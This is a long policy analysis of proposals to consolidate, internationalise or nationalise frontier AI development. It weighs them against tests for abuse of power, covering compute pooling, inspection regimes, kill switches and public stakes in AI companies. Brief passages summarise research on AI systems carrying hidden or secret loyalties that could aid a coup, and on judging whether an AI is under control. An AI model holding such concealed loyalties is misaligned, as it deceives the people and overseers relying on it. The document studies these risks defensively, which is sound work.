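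This would address much of the safety case for consolidation, since only one organisation could build a more powerful base model and no domestic competitor could push it to hurry. It would also preserve more access than Hastings-Woodhouse's design, because opposition parties and universities could choose between suppliers. Companies that used the models every day might discover that the models had a hidden loyalty or that claims about their danger were exaggerated.

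A ban on other business is harder to check than a ban on rival pre-training runs. Adapting an existing model can take a small fraction of the compute needed for pre-training, so the project's managers could hide a private version inside a huge cluster. They would also have the newest model before anyone else. If the government could choose which companies received the models, it could exclude those that served its critics, as it could with the approved list for Mythos in June. The rules would need to guarantee access on equal terms, and an independent monitor would need to see what ran on the cluster.

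The note also describes ways to keep several projects while limiting the leader. Any attempt to train a much more capable model could require a central body's approval. The law could require the leading developer to offer cheap access to models near its best, or to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of its best model's effective compute. Selling weights would limit the leader's advantage but give thieves more places to steal them from, which would weaken the security that motivates consolidation.

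### Secret projects and AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, identifies three ways AI could help a small group seize power. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is openly loyal to them, insiders could build secret loyalties into AI systems, or a few people could keep the most powerful capabilities for themselves. The proposed safeguards include rules against AI helping with a coup, audits for secret loyalties, and sharing frontier systems with several independent groups. The paper also recommends that governments buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier. A single national project would make that impossible unless other developers could still build their own models.

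Secrecy would weaken most of the other safeguards. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Training AGI in Secret Would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that a secret project would rely on a small number of people to judge whether its AI was under control. They would be under pressure to conclude that it was, and outside experts could not correct them. The same few people would decide whose interests the AI served. He wants developers to tell the public what their systems can do, what goals and rules they are trying to give those systems, and why they think the systems are safe.

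The risk of helping China is a strong reason to keep weights and training methods secret, but a much weaker reason to hide a model's general abilities or the rules about whom it obeys. A foreign government would mainly learn from those disclosures how far ahead the project was, while domestic critics could tell whether there was anything they needed to oppose.

*AI 2027* (2025), a fictional forecast by Kokotajlo and four colleagues, shows how consolidation might look. In one of its two endings, the United States slows down to make its AI safer, and the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing companies. The companies have to sell most of their compute to the fictional leader, OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 per cent. The extra compute helps OpenBrain stay ahead of China while it replaces a dangerous model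 with a safer one.

The forced sale goes beyond the Act's clearer powers, which no longer include requisitioning property. It also does poorly on the tests. The order targets companies by their place in the race, which makes some sense if the aim is speed, but it leaves a small committee of company leaders and officials in charge of the most powerful AI. The scenario acknowledges this danger, and in it the people in charge avoid a takeover partly because they distrust one another enough to watch for hidden loyalties.

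## Proposals to pool compute under international control

Few people would be able to see and stop a president's misuse of a purely American AGI project. Bringing in other governments could change that. Researchers have worked out plans for the United States to share votes with a few allies, to consult allies without giving them votes, or to agree with China that neither country will train larger models. Oversight by rivals is the most important test of these plans, because outside control is the main thing they add to a national project.

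### A temporary treaty with nine founders

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to making advanced chips. Other countries, including China, could buy shares and join later. The project would hire one or more AI companies to build AGI, and would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt.

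Countries would have votes in proportion to their shares. The United States would hold 52 per cent, the other founders 15 per cent between them, and countries that respect the project's rules 10 per cent. Later members and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies would get no votes. The United States could therefore settle everyday matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what principles it should follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

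The founders' rule could be the only real limit on the United States in the early years. If only the founders have joined and the other shares carry no votes yet, the United States would have 52/67 of the votes, or about 78 per cent, and could reach two-thirds by itself. Yet the draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* requires only two-thirds of the votes and omits the founders' rule.

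Members would need the project's approval to train any model with more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that make up a training run. They would also have to accept checks that the model was not learning to automate AI research. In return they would get profits, votes and the right to buy frontier chips.

Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they kept to the same training limit and did not attack members. They would get some of the profits, paid access to models the project had opened to outsiders, and promises that members would not use AI to violate any country's sovereignty or to persecute people at home. The project would shut all other countries out of AI-related trade. Forethought hopes this would give outsiders less reason to steal the weights or start a race.

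The members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of reaching AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. The model is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States held 60.1 per cent of the votes under interim agreements in 1964. Important decisions needed another 12.5 per cent, so it needed support from at least some Europeans. Talks on permanent terms began in 1969, and the agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40 per cent.

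Intelsat shows that a dominant country can promise to renegotiate and then accept less power. But AGI might help the United States overpower its partners, which communications satellites could not do. By the deadline to renegotiate, the United States could have had AGI for up to five years, and the draft treaty has no rule for what happens if the members fail to agree.

### An allied partnership that Washington would control

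*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and leading AI and chip companies. Its closest model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies shared the development costs and got limited access to the technology. The partners would first train a pilot model on a shared cluster, then decide every year or two whether to build a larger one. Belfield thinks the US government would probably refuse to let its partners outvote it. It would consult them before deciding, and they could object or leave.

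Belfield ranks this allied partnership against a project run by companies and one run by a single government. The partnership ranks first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse, including the use of AI to erode democracy. The national project ranks first for security but last for avoiding a race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse. The company project ranks first only for feasibility, where the partnership ranks last.

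These rankings are Belfield's judgements, and the misuse ranking depends on how much the partners could see and do. Belfield argues that Washington would have to keep most partners roughly content or they would withdraw. The threat of withdrawal might prevent a reckless training run, because the partners would know about it in advance. It would do less to stop officials from quietly using a finished model against American voters.

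Manufacturers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps only to it. Other buyers would get the chips once the partnership had moved on to the next generation. The partnership would not ban other frontier projects, but they would struggle to keep up without the latest chips, so this form of pooling needs no fixed compute threshold. Belfield accepts that this arrangement would concentrate power, going "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one", and calls for strong oversight by Congress and the courts.

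### A US–China halt with a limit of 16 chips

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose pooling chips to stop frontier development rather than to carry it out. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. Their draft measures clusters in units of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

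| What the limit covers | Rule |
|---|---|
| A cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 | Must be in a declared and monitored site within 120 days |
| Training above 10²² FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from approved exceptions |

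The limit on chips supports the limits on training. On the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ useful operations a second. The time they need to reach 10²² FLOP is

10²² / (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds,

or about a week. Reaching 10²⁴ would take about two years, so a small hidden cluster would be a very slow way to break the ban.

Better training methods would weaken this protection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP (10²⁴/3⁴). The same 16 chips could train it in nine days.

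The draft therefore also restricts research into major improvements in training general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across many sites, and advances in AI chips. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis could continue.

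Large data centres could stay where they are and keep their present owners. Owners of smaller clusters above the limit might have to move their chips into larger sites and use them remotely. Existing models could keep running, partly because Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running them would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. AI now does a growing share of the leading developers' research, so inspectors would probably also have to check what people were using the models for. The drafters expected this to be harder than detecting a new training run.

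An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as members at first, would govern the agreement by consensus. A country that suspected a secret site could request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice. If the Council approved, the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Both the host and the requesting country would have to approve the inspectors, and no country would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

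The consensus rule is a serious weakness because it would let either Washington or Beijing veto a challenge inspection on its own territory. Permanent monitoring at declared sites and each country's spying would partly make up for this.

The agreement would have no end date. A country could leave with 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Before leaving, it would have to give up or disable its larger clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other countries could still use sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes if it later tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such barriers are hard to enforce. North Korea, for example, left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions.

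### Why a rival can be a better inspector than an ally

An ally that discovers abuse may keep quiet because it shares in the profits, needs access to the models or depends on the host for its defence. Belfield doubts that America's East Asian allies could credibly break away to join another project, because they rely on American protection against China. China has less to lose by accusing the United States and would fear that a hidden training run was aimed at it, so its inspectors would probably look harder than an ally's.

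But a rival might also invent violations or use its visits to steal secrets. The US–China draft reduces the risk of theft by forbidding inspectors to take data or storage devices out of a training site, but this would also leave them with less evidence to show anyone who doubted their accusations. Plans for a "CERN for AI" borrow from the European physics laboratory, where scientists from rival states can work together on the same machines. Belfield rejects that kind of access for frontier AI because he considers the risk of theft too high.

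A rival government mainly fears abuse that could hurt it. If an American president used a permitted model to track opposition organisers, China would lose little and might be doing the same to its own critics. If Beijing exposed the president, Washington could expose Beijing, so both governments might prefer silence. The draft would not force either to disclose the abuse, because inspectors would look for banned training rather than political uses of existing models.

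Allies could reach a similar understanding. Forethought thinks democracies are less likely to do so, because few of their leaders want authoritarian rule and each would demand protection against the others. This is good reason to expect allies to object if the United States used AGI to dominate them, but weaker reason to expect them to risk an alliance over surveillance of American voters.

Foreign inspectors therefore cannot replace a domestic opposition. The inspection team could include opposition legislators from the host country, with the right to see how officials use the models. The committee that oversaw the American atomic monopoly, for example, had guaranteed seats for the minority party. None of the three plans reserves a place for the opposition.

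### If the host government seized the site

Forethought's proposal includes safeguards in case the United States takes over the data centres after building AGI. Half the project's compute would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights so that unlocking them would require six founders acting together.

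It suggests Shamir's secret sharing as one method. The project would choose a random polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is the encryption key, and give each founder one point on the curve. Any six founders could combine their points to work out the curve, and therefore the key. Five points fit every possible key equally well, so five founders who combined theirs would learn nothing about the key.

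If the United States seized its half of the compute, the other eight founders could switch those chips off. Together they would hold more than six shares, enough to unlock the weights and run the model on their own half. The United States would therefore have much less to gain from a seizure.

These protections would be weaker in practice. Chips normally can't run a model until it is decrypted, so soldiers who captured a working data centre might get the weights without using anyone's share. They might also disconnect the kill switches before anyone used them. Forethought admits that the United States might refuse the switches, and suggests letting each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy them. If the chips were divided in proportion to the founders' shares, the eight founders other than the United States could destroy only 15/67 of them, about 22 per cent.

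In Belfield's partnership, the clusters would be in the United States and American security agencies would guard them, so no ally could physically stop a president from seizing them. Allies could withhold money and chip-making equipment, including the Dutch company ASML's machines, which are essential for the most advanced chips. This could hold back the next cluster but would leave the president with the existing chips and weights. Belfield also considers sending copies of the weights to licensed organisations in allied countries. That would let allies keep using the latest model they had received even if the president cut off their access to American servers.

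Under the US–China agreement, China would know something was wrong as soon as the United States expelled Chinese inspectors. China could respond with sanctions, sabotage or even an attack. That threat might deter an open race to superintelligence, but few governments would risk a war over a smaller abuse. The draft allows for chips that the Council could disable remotely, but the host could apparently veto that too. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option, in which each country could permanently shut down the other's clusters.

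The agreement could make a domestic seizure easier. It would put chips in fewer places and require each government to keep a register of their locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. A ruler could take control of the sites while obeying every limit on training and letting the foreign inspectors stay. The ruler could also cut off an opposition party's access to existing models without violating the agreement.

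### The other four tests and university clusters

| Test | AGI treaty | Allied partnership | US–China halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is targeted | Mostly pass: one training limit for all members, though the project chooses which companies get its contracts | Unclear: it depends on who gets chips and licences | Mostly pass: one size limit for all, though sensitive government sites may face lighter inspection |
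| Due process | Weak: no appeal for a company that loses the right to train | Weak: companies join by agreement, but those that refuse could lose access to the newest chips | Partial: owners keep their chips and might get compensation, but unauthorised training above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence |
| End date | Pass on paper: five years after AGI or 2045 | Fail: none, though each new cluster needs a fresh decision | Fail: unlimited, with a review every three years |
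| Opposition and academic access | Mixed: small clusters are free, but the project controls access to its models | Mixed: older chips and licensed access to models | Mixed: existing models stay available, but research limits reach universities |

The lighter inspection of sensitive sites would create a gap in the US–China agreement. Lighter inspection makes sense as a way to protect military secrets, but a ruler planning abuse would probably use those sites.

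The limits would affect university laboratories differently depending on how many chips they have. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares the 16-chip limit to the size of a well-funded university laboratory's cluster. A laboratory at or below the limit could keep its chips without permanent monitoring, but it would still need approval from American and Chinese inspectors for any training run above 10²² FLOP, a total its chips could reach in a week. A laboratory with three standard eight-chip servers in one building would be over the limit and might have to move them into a monitored data centre.

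The research rules would apply to universities of any size. A computer scientist could train a system to read medical scans but might not be allowed to teach a new method that made general-purpose models much cheaper to train. The agreement's technical body could permit larger training runs for safety tests, so academics who wanted to challenge the body's view of the danger might need its permission to gather evidence.

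Under the AGI treaty, the training limit would barely affect universities, since 16 H100s would need about 2,000 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. But only members could buy frontier chips, so universities in other countries could be left with old ones. In the allied partnership, universities could keep clusters of any size but might have to wait for newer chips. The licence terms would determine whether universities and opposition parties could use the best models.

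### Bureaucracy, feasibility and a lasting world authority

An international project could be slow, fall behind a competitor or make dangerous mistakes because too many governments were involved. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) answers that allies would have a real say in only a few decisions and the United States would run everything else. That would speed up the project but leave officials' everyday use of a deployed model largely to Washington. Belfield concedes that an allied partnership would be more bureaucratic than the market, and that the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and overspending. Funding one cluster at a time would at least let the partners stop after a bad result.

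The US government also has little obvious reason to share control. Forethought replies that allies could offer money, skilled staff and a secure supply of chips, or threaten to withhold chip-making equipment. The threats would be more believable if American leaders thought AGI might lead quickly to superintelligence. Forethought thinks a project would more likely have to win over leaders who do not expect this, and that the offer to share costs would matter more to them.

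An agreement with China looks even harder. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist today. MIRI argues that a crisis or near miss could create it suddenly, and suggests starting with shared information and secure lines between officials. Critics fear that other countries would keep developing AI, but MIRI replies that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could detect and deter them. This is plausible while frontier training needs thousands of scarce chips, but one large improvement in training methods could remove that requirement.

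Some critics worry that an international project would never give up its power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the first project might be able to disarm other countries and stop anyone else from catching up. Its governing board would then be a world government in practice. To reduce this risk, the paper proposes sharing control between several democracies, making the arrangement temporary and fixing each country's votes so that none could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens.

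It favours this over giving every country a vote, partly because of a survey in 24 countries. In the survey, 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project.

A deadline would be of little use if the project had become too powerful for anyone to enforce it. Splitting keys among the members and placing compute in several countries might help, but only if the members did this before AGI arrived. The plan's author has also become more hesitant about an international project, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI safe.

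Scher and colleagues think a halt would prevent a worse concentration of power, because without one, between one and ten people might control superintelligence. They admit that an authoritarian government could misuse centralised chips and the tracking of researchers, and suggest narrow powers, transparency and international control as safeguards. Their argument is strongest for someone who expects superintelligence soon. Someone who thinks it is decades away would be accepting long-term surveillance of researchers for a much smaller benefit. The halt might also only delay a world authority, because one possible condition for lifting it is a globally monitored project to develop AI.

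## Proposals for public ownership of AI companies

The national and international projects would change who runs frontier compute, mostly without changing who owns the AI companies. Other proposals would change ownership. In 2026 people used "nationalization" to mean three different things: the government taking a shareholding, taking over companies that fail in the market, or confiscating companies without paying for them. These differ in who would appoint the directors, who could order a company to change or withhold a model, and what the owners would get.

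### Bernie Sanders's half share

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont, released the text of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It covers companies whose AI and robotics businesses take in more than $200 million a year. Each company would have to separate those businesses from any others it owns and give the government half the shares as a tax.

The company would create new shares for this. If it has *S* shares and the government is to hold a fraction *f* of the new total, the number it must issue is

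*N* = *fS* / (1 − *f*).

For a half stake, the number of new shares, *N*, equals the number of existing shares, *S*. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, and someone who had owned 10 per cent would then own 5 per cent. The owners would get nothing in return. A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. Paying out 5 per cent of that each year would distribute $350 billion, or just over $1,000 per person.

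Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares and choose its directors at each company. The president would appoint them with the Senate's consent, choosing four from a list written by the Senate majority leader and three from a list written by the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to the same party. All seven would have the same protection from dismissal as the atomic energy commissioners of 1946.

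The party limit is weaker than it looks, because the other three commissioners could be independents who support the president. Control of the lists matters more, and it depends on which party runs Congress. In 2026 the president's party ran both houses, so his allies would have written every list. From January 2027 his opponents would write them all. The commission would therefore be least independent when Congress could not restrain the president either.

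The commissioners would have to work through shareholder votes and the board to change a company's model, since they could not order the change directly. In a newspaper article, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders promised the government "equal representation" on each board. On an evenly split board, neither public nor private directors could act without support from the other group, which would be a useful check on both. But under the bill, the commission would elect as many directors as its shares allow. Many small shareholders never vote, so a single owner with half the shares might win most contested elections.

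The fund's directors would have to promote goals that include public safety and worker welfare, even at the other owners' expense. Nobody could challenge a decision for serving those goals. A shareholder could presumably still argue that safety was a pretext for withholding a model, but would have to prove it.

The bill also bans the commission from coordinating the competitive conduct of rival companies. *An End to AI Competition?*, from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, questions whether anyone could enforce the ban when the fund's directors at every company have the same goals. The ban may also not cover the most worrying kind of coordination. If every company stopped serving the same political party, a court might not regard that as competitive conduct.

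Roll Call (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Their control ends in January, but President Trump could still veto the bill.

### Trump's interest in smaller stakes

Trump has talked about public stakes in AI companies without settling on a plan. In June he told reporters that he wanted the public to become "a partner with the companies". Officials and executives had discussed companies handing over shares voluntarily, according to *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026). Two weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had not said how large a stake it wanted or how it would use one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly favoured a wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put the money into Trump Accounts, a savings scheme for children.

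In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the government 5 per cent of the company, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. Trump had claimed to have spoken to "all" the companies, but an unnamed source told Reuters that Anthropic and the administration had not discussed a stake, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake*.

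The government's stake in Intel is the main precedent. The government owns about 10 per cent of the company and is its largest shareholder, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. Officials paid for the shares with grant money left over from an existing chip law, so Congress did not have to approve new spending. Intel said at the time that the stake was passive and came without a board seat. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that a deal with AI companies would probably need an act of Congress, and that it is unclear what a stake would achieve beyond a closer relationship with the government.

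A small stake like this would give a president little formal power over AI models, but it could still help him politically. Payments into accounts that carry his name might win votes. He could also negotiate with each company separately and demand more from his critics. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) describes the idea as Trump "demanding a cut to avoid attacking these companies". When the press reported OpenAI's offer, the company was still holding back GPT-5.6 at the government's request. There is no evidence that the two were connected, and Altman had first pitched the idea in early 2025. But a company that needs officials' goodwill to release its products would find it hard to refuse them shares.

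Ownership could also make the government less careful about safety. Quartz describes a critic's concern that a government with a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic would want to regulate the company lightly and rescue it in a crisis. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, though Congress could still pay for one with other money.

### Takeover after failure, and confiscation

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders (not the senator) argue that the government should turn the two companies into public agencies only if investors give up on them, rather than let them disappear. They argue that the companies may never make a lasting profit because models are expensive to train and lose their value within months.

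One proposal would split each AI company in two. A public body like a national laboratory would develop the models under congressional supervision. The computing side would run like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners and regulated prices. The utility plan is unusual among the proposals because it would spread control of compute instead of concentrating it.

The essay does not specify who would appoint the laboratory's leaders or decide whether to release a model. The heads of federal agencies normally answer to the president, so Congress would have to pass a law to make the laboratory independent. Schneier and Sanders also want the most important models to be open. If that means publishing the weights, officials could not later take a model away from the political opposition or from criminals.

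They do not set a price for the companies, but they reject a "golden parachute" for executives and investors. Even full compensation might be small after a market collapse. Their condition has not been met, at least for Anthropic, which the Associated Press reported had made the largest initial share sale on record in November 2026.

In autumn 2026 the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for the American left to take the AI companies from their owners without delay. Some readers thought he was proposing a bailout, and one pointed out that France had paid industry huge sums for its nationalizations in the 1980s. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) replied that the owners "should get nothing". He called them "oligarchs wielding a weapon of mass destruction" and suggested using the Defense Production Act to take the companies.

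That Act no longer contains a power to requisition property, and confiscation without payment would face an obvious Fifth Amendment challenge. Confiscation would also not settle who should run the companies afterward. Ackerman is alarmed that the AI industry is embedding itself in the security state, but using the Act could give the security state more control over the same technology, because Congress gave the Act's powers to the president, who commands the security state. The president, or an official he chose, could then appoint the managers and order them to change or withhold a model, unless Congress had assigned those decisions to someone else.

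### Where "potential nationalization" comes from

The Cairo Review quotes the phrase "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" from Senator Blackburn's draft bill. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) dates that draft to March 2026 and criticises it for directing the Energy Department to study nationalization. The same wording appeared earlier in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) introduced on 29 September 2025.

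The AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The programme would, among other tasks, draw up options, such as nationalization, for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. This clause would not allow the department to seize anything. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* welcomes the clause as a sign that the senators take superintelligence seriously.

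Another part of the bill would immediately give officials more power by requiring developers to hand over their model weights if the energy secretary asked for them as part of the programme. A company that refused could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, but the bill does not require the department to delete the weights it had collected.

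### Objections to state ownership, and the supporters' reply

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes every form of public ownership. He works for the institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. He distinguishes "hard" nationalization (outright ownership) from "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing, but objects to both for the same reason. He argues that competition reveals which ideas work, whereas a government that owned part of the industry would have to decide which companies and technical approaches deserve support. He would rather address concerns about jobs or safety with broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone.

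His preference for general rules makes sense as a guard against favouritism, since a president can use individual deals to reward friends. But a general rule requiring official approval for every new model would give the government more control than a small shareholding would.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, is more worried about political control. On 5 June he warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun. He compared a central government AI to a central bank digital currency, state-issued electronic money that many conservatives fear would let officials monitor or block payments. He thought the AI would be worse because it could "curate reality", watch the population and make benefits depend on approved behaviour, as Ma reports.

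This warning applies best to a takeover that leaves one public body running the main models, and less well to Sanders's bill, under which the companies would stay separate and private shareholders would keep half of each. Still, one commission would have directors at all of them, and the private directors might not resist it. The American Action Forum suggests that fear of government retribution could change their votes.

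Supporters reply that power over AI is already concentrated. Sanders writes that "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" now decide the technology's future, and Ackerman adds that the public cannot see inside their laboratories. They are right that voters have no way to remove the head of an AI company, but company heads cannot arrest anyone, and they have competitors who would like to expose any abuse. Adding the state's power to a company's would make the problem worse unless the new owners were easier to remove or watch than the old ones. Sanders's bill would make them somewhat easier to watch by requiring the commission to publish its votes at least every three months.

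### Control without ownership

China shows how much control a government can have over AI companies without buying them. Developers have to file their models with regulators. Officials can also influence developers through cybersecurity reviews, data rules and informal guidance, and state-owned companies are important partners and customers for them. The state is also becoming a major supplier of compute. The Cairo Review describes a push for large state-owned companies to build more computing capacity. It also describes plans for national monitoring and dispatch, which would let officials influence where that capacity goes.

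Beijing has reasons to stop short of a formal takeover, which might damage the companies it wants to control. The best of them depend on engineers who could leave and on the freedom to experiment. The Cairo Review predicts that even in a crisis the government would first tighten licensing, place party representatives deeper inside companies, restrict foreign access to models and issue direct instructions.

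In the United States, the Commerce Department also took Fable offline without owning a share of Anthropic, a week after Sacks warned about government ownership. In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a Department of Artificial Intelligence that would have to approve advanced models before their public release, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). That bill would give the government a more direct way to withhold a model than Sanders's plan to own half of every large AI company.

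Control depends less on the size of a shareholding than on who can stop a release, change a model's instructions, cut off a customer or reassign the chips, and on who can dismiss the people making those decisions.

Ownership still matters because it can make control harder to see. A regulator usually has to issue an order, which a company can publish and challenge in court, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon's. An owner can replace the managers and have the new ones make the same change as an ordinary business decision. Once the trustees who took over Koza İpek's newspapers controlled the management, they did not need a censorship order for each article.

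### The three ideas under the five tests

| Test | Sanders's half stake | Takeover after market failure | Confiscation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is targeted | Pass: one revenue threshold for the whole industry | Unclear: the essay names two companies and does not define failure | Weak: it is aimed at the industry, but the case for it rests partly on who the owners are |
| Due process | Partial: Congress would vote first and owners could sue, but they would get nothing for the new shares | Unclear: no price or procedure | Fail: no compensation |
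| End date | Fail: the stake is permanent | Fail: no date for a return to private ownership | Fail: the aim is to remove the owners for good |
| Oversight by rivals | Mixed: party limits and published votes, but the majority leaders write the lists | Partial: Congress would supervise the laboratory | Fail if the president acts alone under existing law |
| Opposition and academic access | No guarantee, though customers could still choose between companies | Potentially strong: open models and regional compute | No guarantee |

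All three proposals fail the end-date test, but permanence is less suspicious here than in an emergency takeover. Alaska has run a public fund on its oil revenues for 50 years and pays residents a yearly dividend from it, which doesn't need an end date. A permanent vote on what AI models may do is more concerning. Congress could let an AI fund keep its shares and income indefinitely but have its voting rights lapse every few years unless Congress renewed them.

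The proposal for a takeover after market failure does not address the risk that the government could help cause the failure. A president who wanted to take over a critic's company could cut off its contracts and frighten its customers, much as the administration did to Anthropic in early 2026, and then offer to rescue what was left. To guard against this, the law would need an independent body, such as a bankruptcy court, to decide whether the company had really failed and whether the government had contributed to it.

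## How far the five tests can be trusted

The five tests come from legal theory and a handful of cases, too few to show how often a test gives the wrong answer. Political scientists have studied many more states of emergency. Their studies show how often emergency powers go together with democratic decline and which safeguards seem to help, but none of them scores emergencies on the five tests or covers a takeover of compute.

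### Emergencies and democratic decline

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), Lührmann and Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that the democracies were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The researchers explained their method in a 2019 Good Authority article about an earlier version of the study, *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy*. They measured democracy with data from the V-Dem Institute, which collects the judgements of more than 3,000 country experts. The data showed 54 cases in which democracy had eroded substantially or broken down. They combined these cases with records of declared emergencies and adjusted for other influences, such as economic development and inequality.

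The 75 per cent is a relative increase. If 4 democracies in 100 would otherwise start to erode in a given year (an invented figure), 7 in 100 would do so under an emergency. A declared emergency is therefore a good reason to watch a government more closely but weak evidence that its leader is trying to entrench their rule. An earlier version of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney 2019), put the increase at 59 per cent, also for 60 democracies over the same years.

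Causation is harder to establish. A wave of terrorism can lead a government to declare an emergency and can also damage democracy directly, so emergencies and democratic decline would appear together even if emergency powers did no harm. A ruler who is already weakening the courts may also declare emergencies more readily. The 2019 version compares emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also worsen it. Adjusting for wealth and inequality does not separate these explanations.

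Knowing what set off an emergency helps a little. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, a study of consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018, Peltz found that emergencies declared over man-made domestic events were associated with democratic decline, while those declared after natural disasters were not. Man-made crises may do more damage to democracy in themselves, or they may give a ruler more freedom to decide who the enemy is. A danger from AI would be man-made and harder for outsiders to verify than a flood.

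Peltz also found that abuse was less likely where the high court was independent and opposition parties could investigate the government. This is the best statistical support for two of the tests, due process and oversight by rivals. But these countries also differ from others in many other ways, and some of those differences may explain why abuse was less likely.

Other research suggests that declared emergencies are only part of the problem. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, a law review essay, tentatively concludes that terrorism harms democracy mainly by speeding up the growth of the state and making politics more hostile to opposition, rather than through emergency powers. If so, what a government builds during a crisis may matter more than the legal power it used to build it. Some rulers avoid formal declarations altogether. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, India's government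 issued so many presidential orders that they amounted to "undeclared rule by executive decree". Studies that count declarations leave out such cases, and would also leave out both of the US government's actions against Anthropic in 2026, which relied on procurement and export laws.

### How often temporary powers end

In the early 1970s a US Senate committee found that four national emergencies were in force at once, the oldest dating from 1933. It also counted 470 legal provisions that gave the executive extraordinary powers in an emergency. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. The Act also let the two houses end an emergency early by a resolution that did not need the president's signature, but the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* explains that a Supreme Court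 ruling in 1983 effectively invalidated that method. Since 1985 Congress has needed a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 89 declarations between November 1979 and July 2025. As of late June 2026, 44 of them were still being renewed. Of the 56 declared before 2016, 24 were still running, or 43 per cent. The oldest concerns Iranian government property and dates from the hostage crisis of 1979. Congress itself ended only one of the 89, the Covid-19 emergency, in April 2023.

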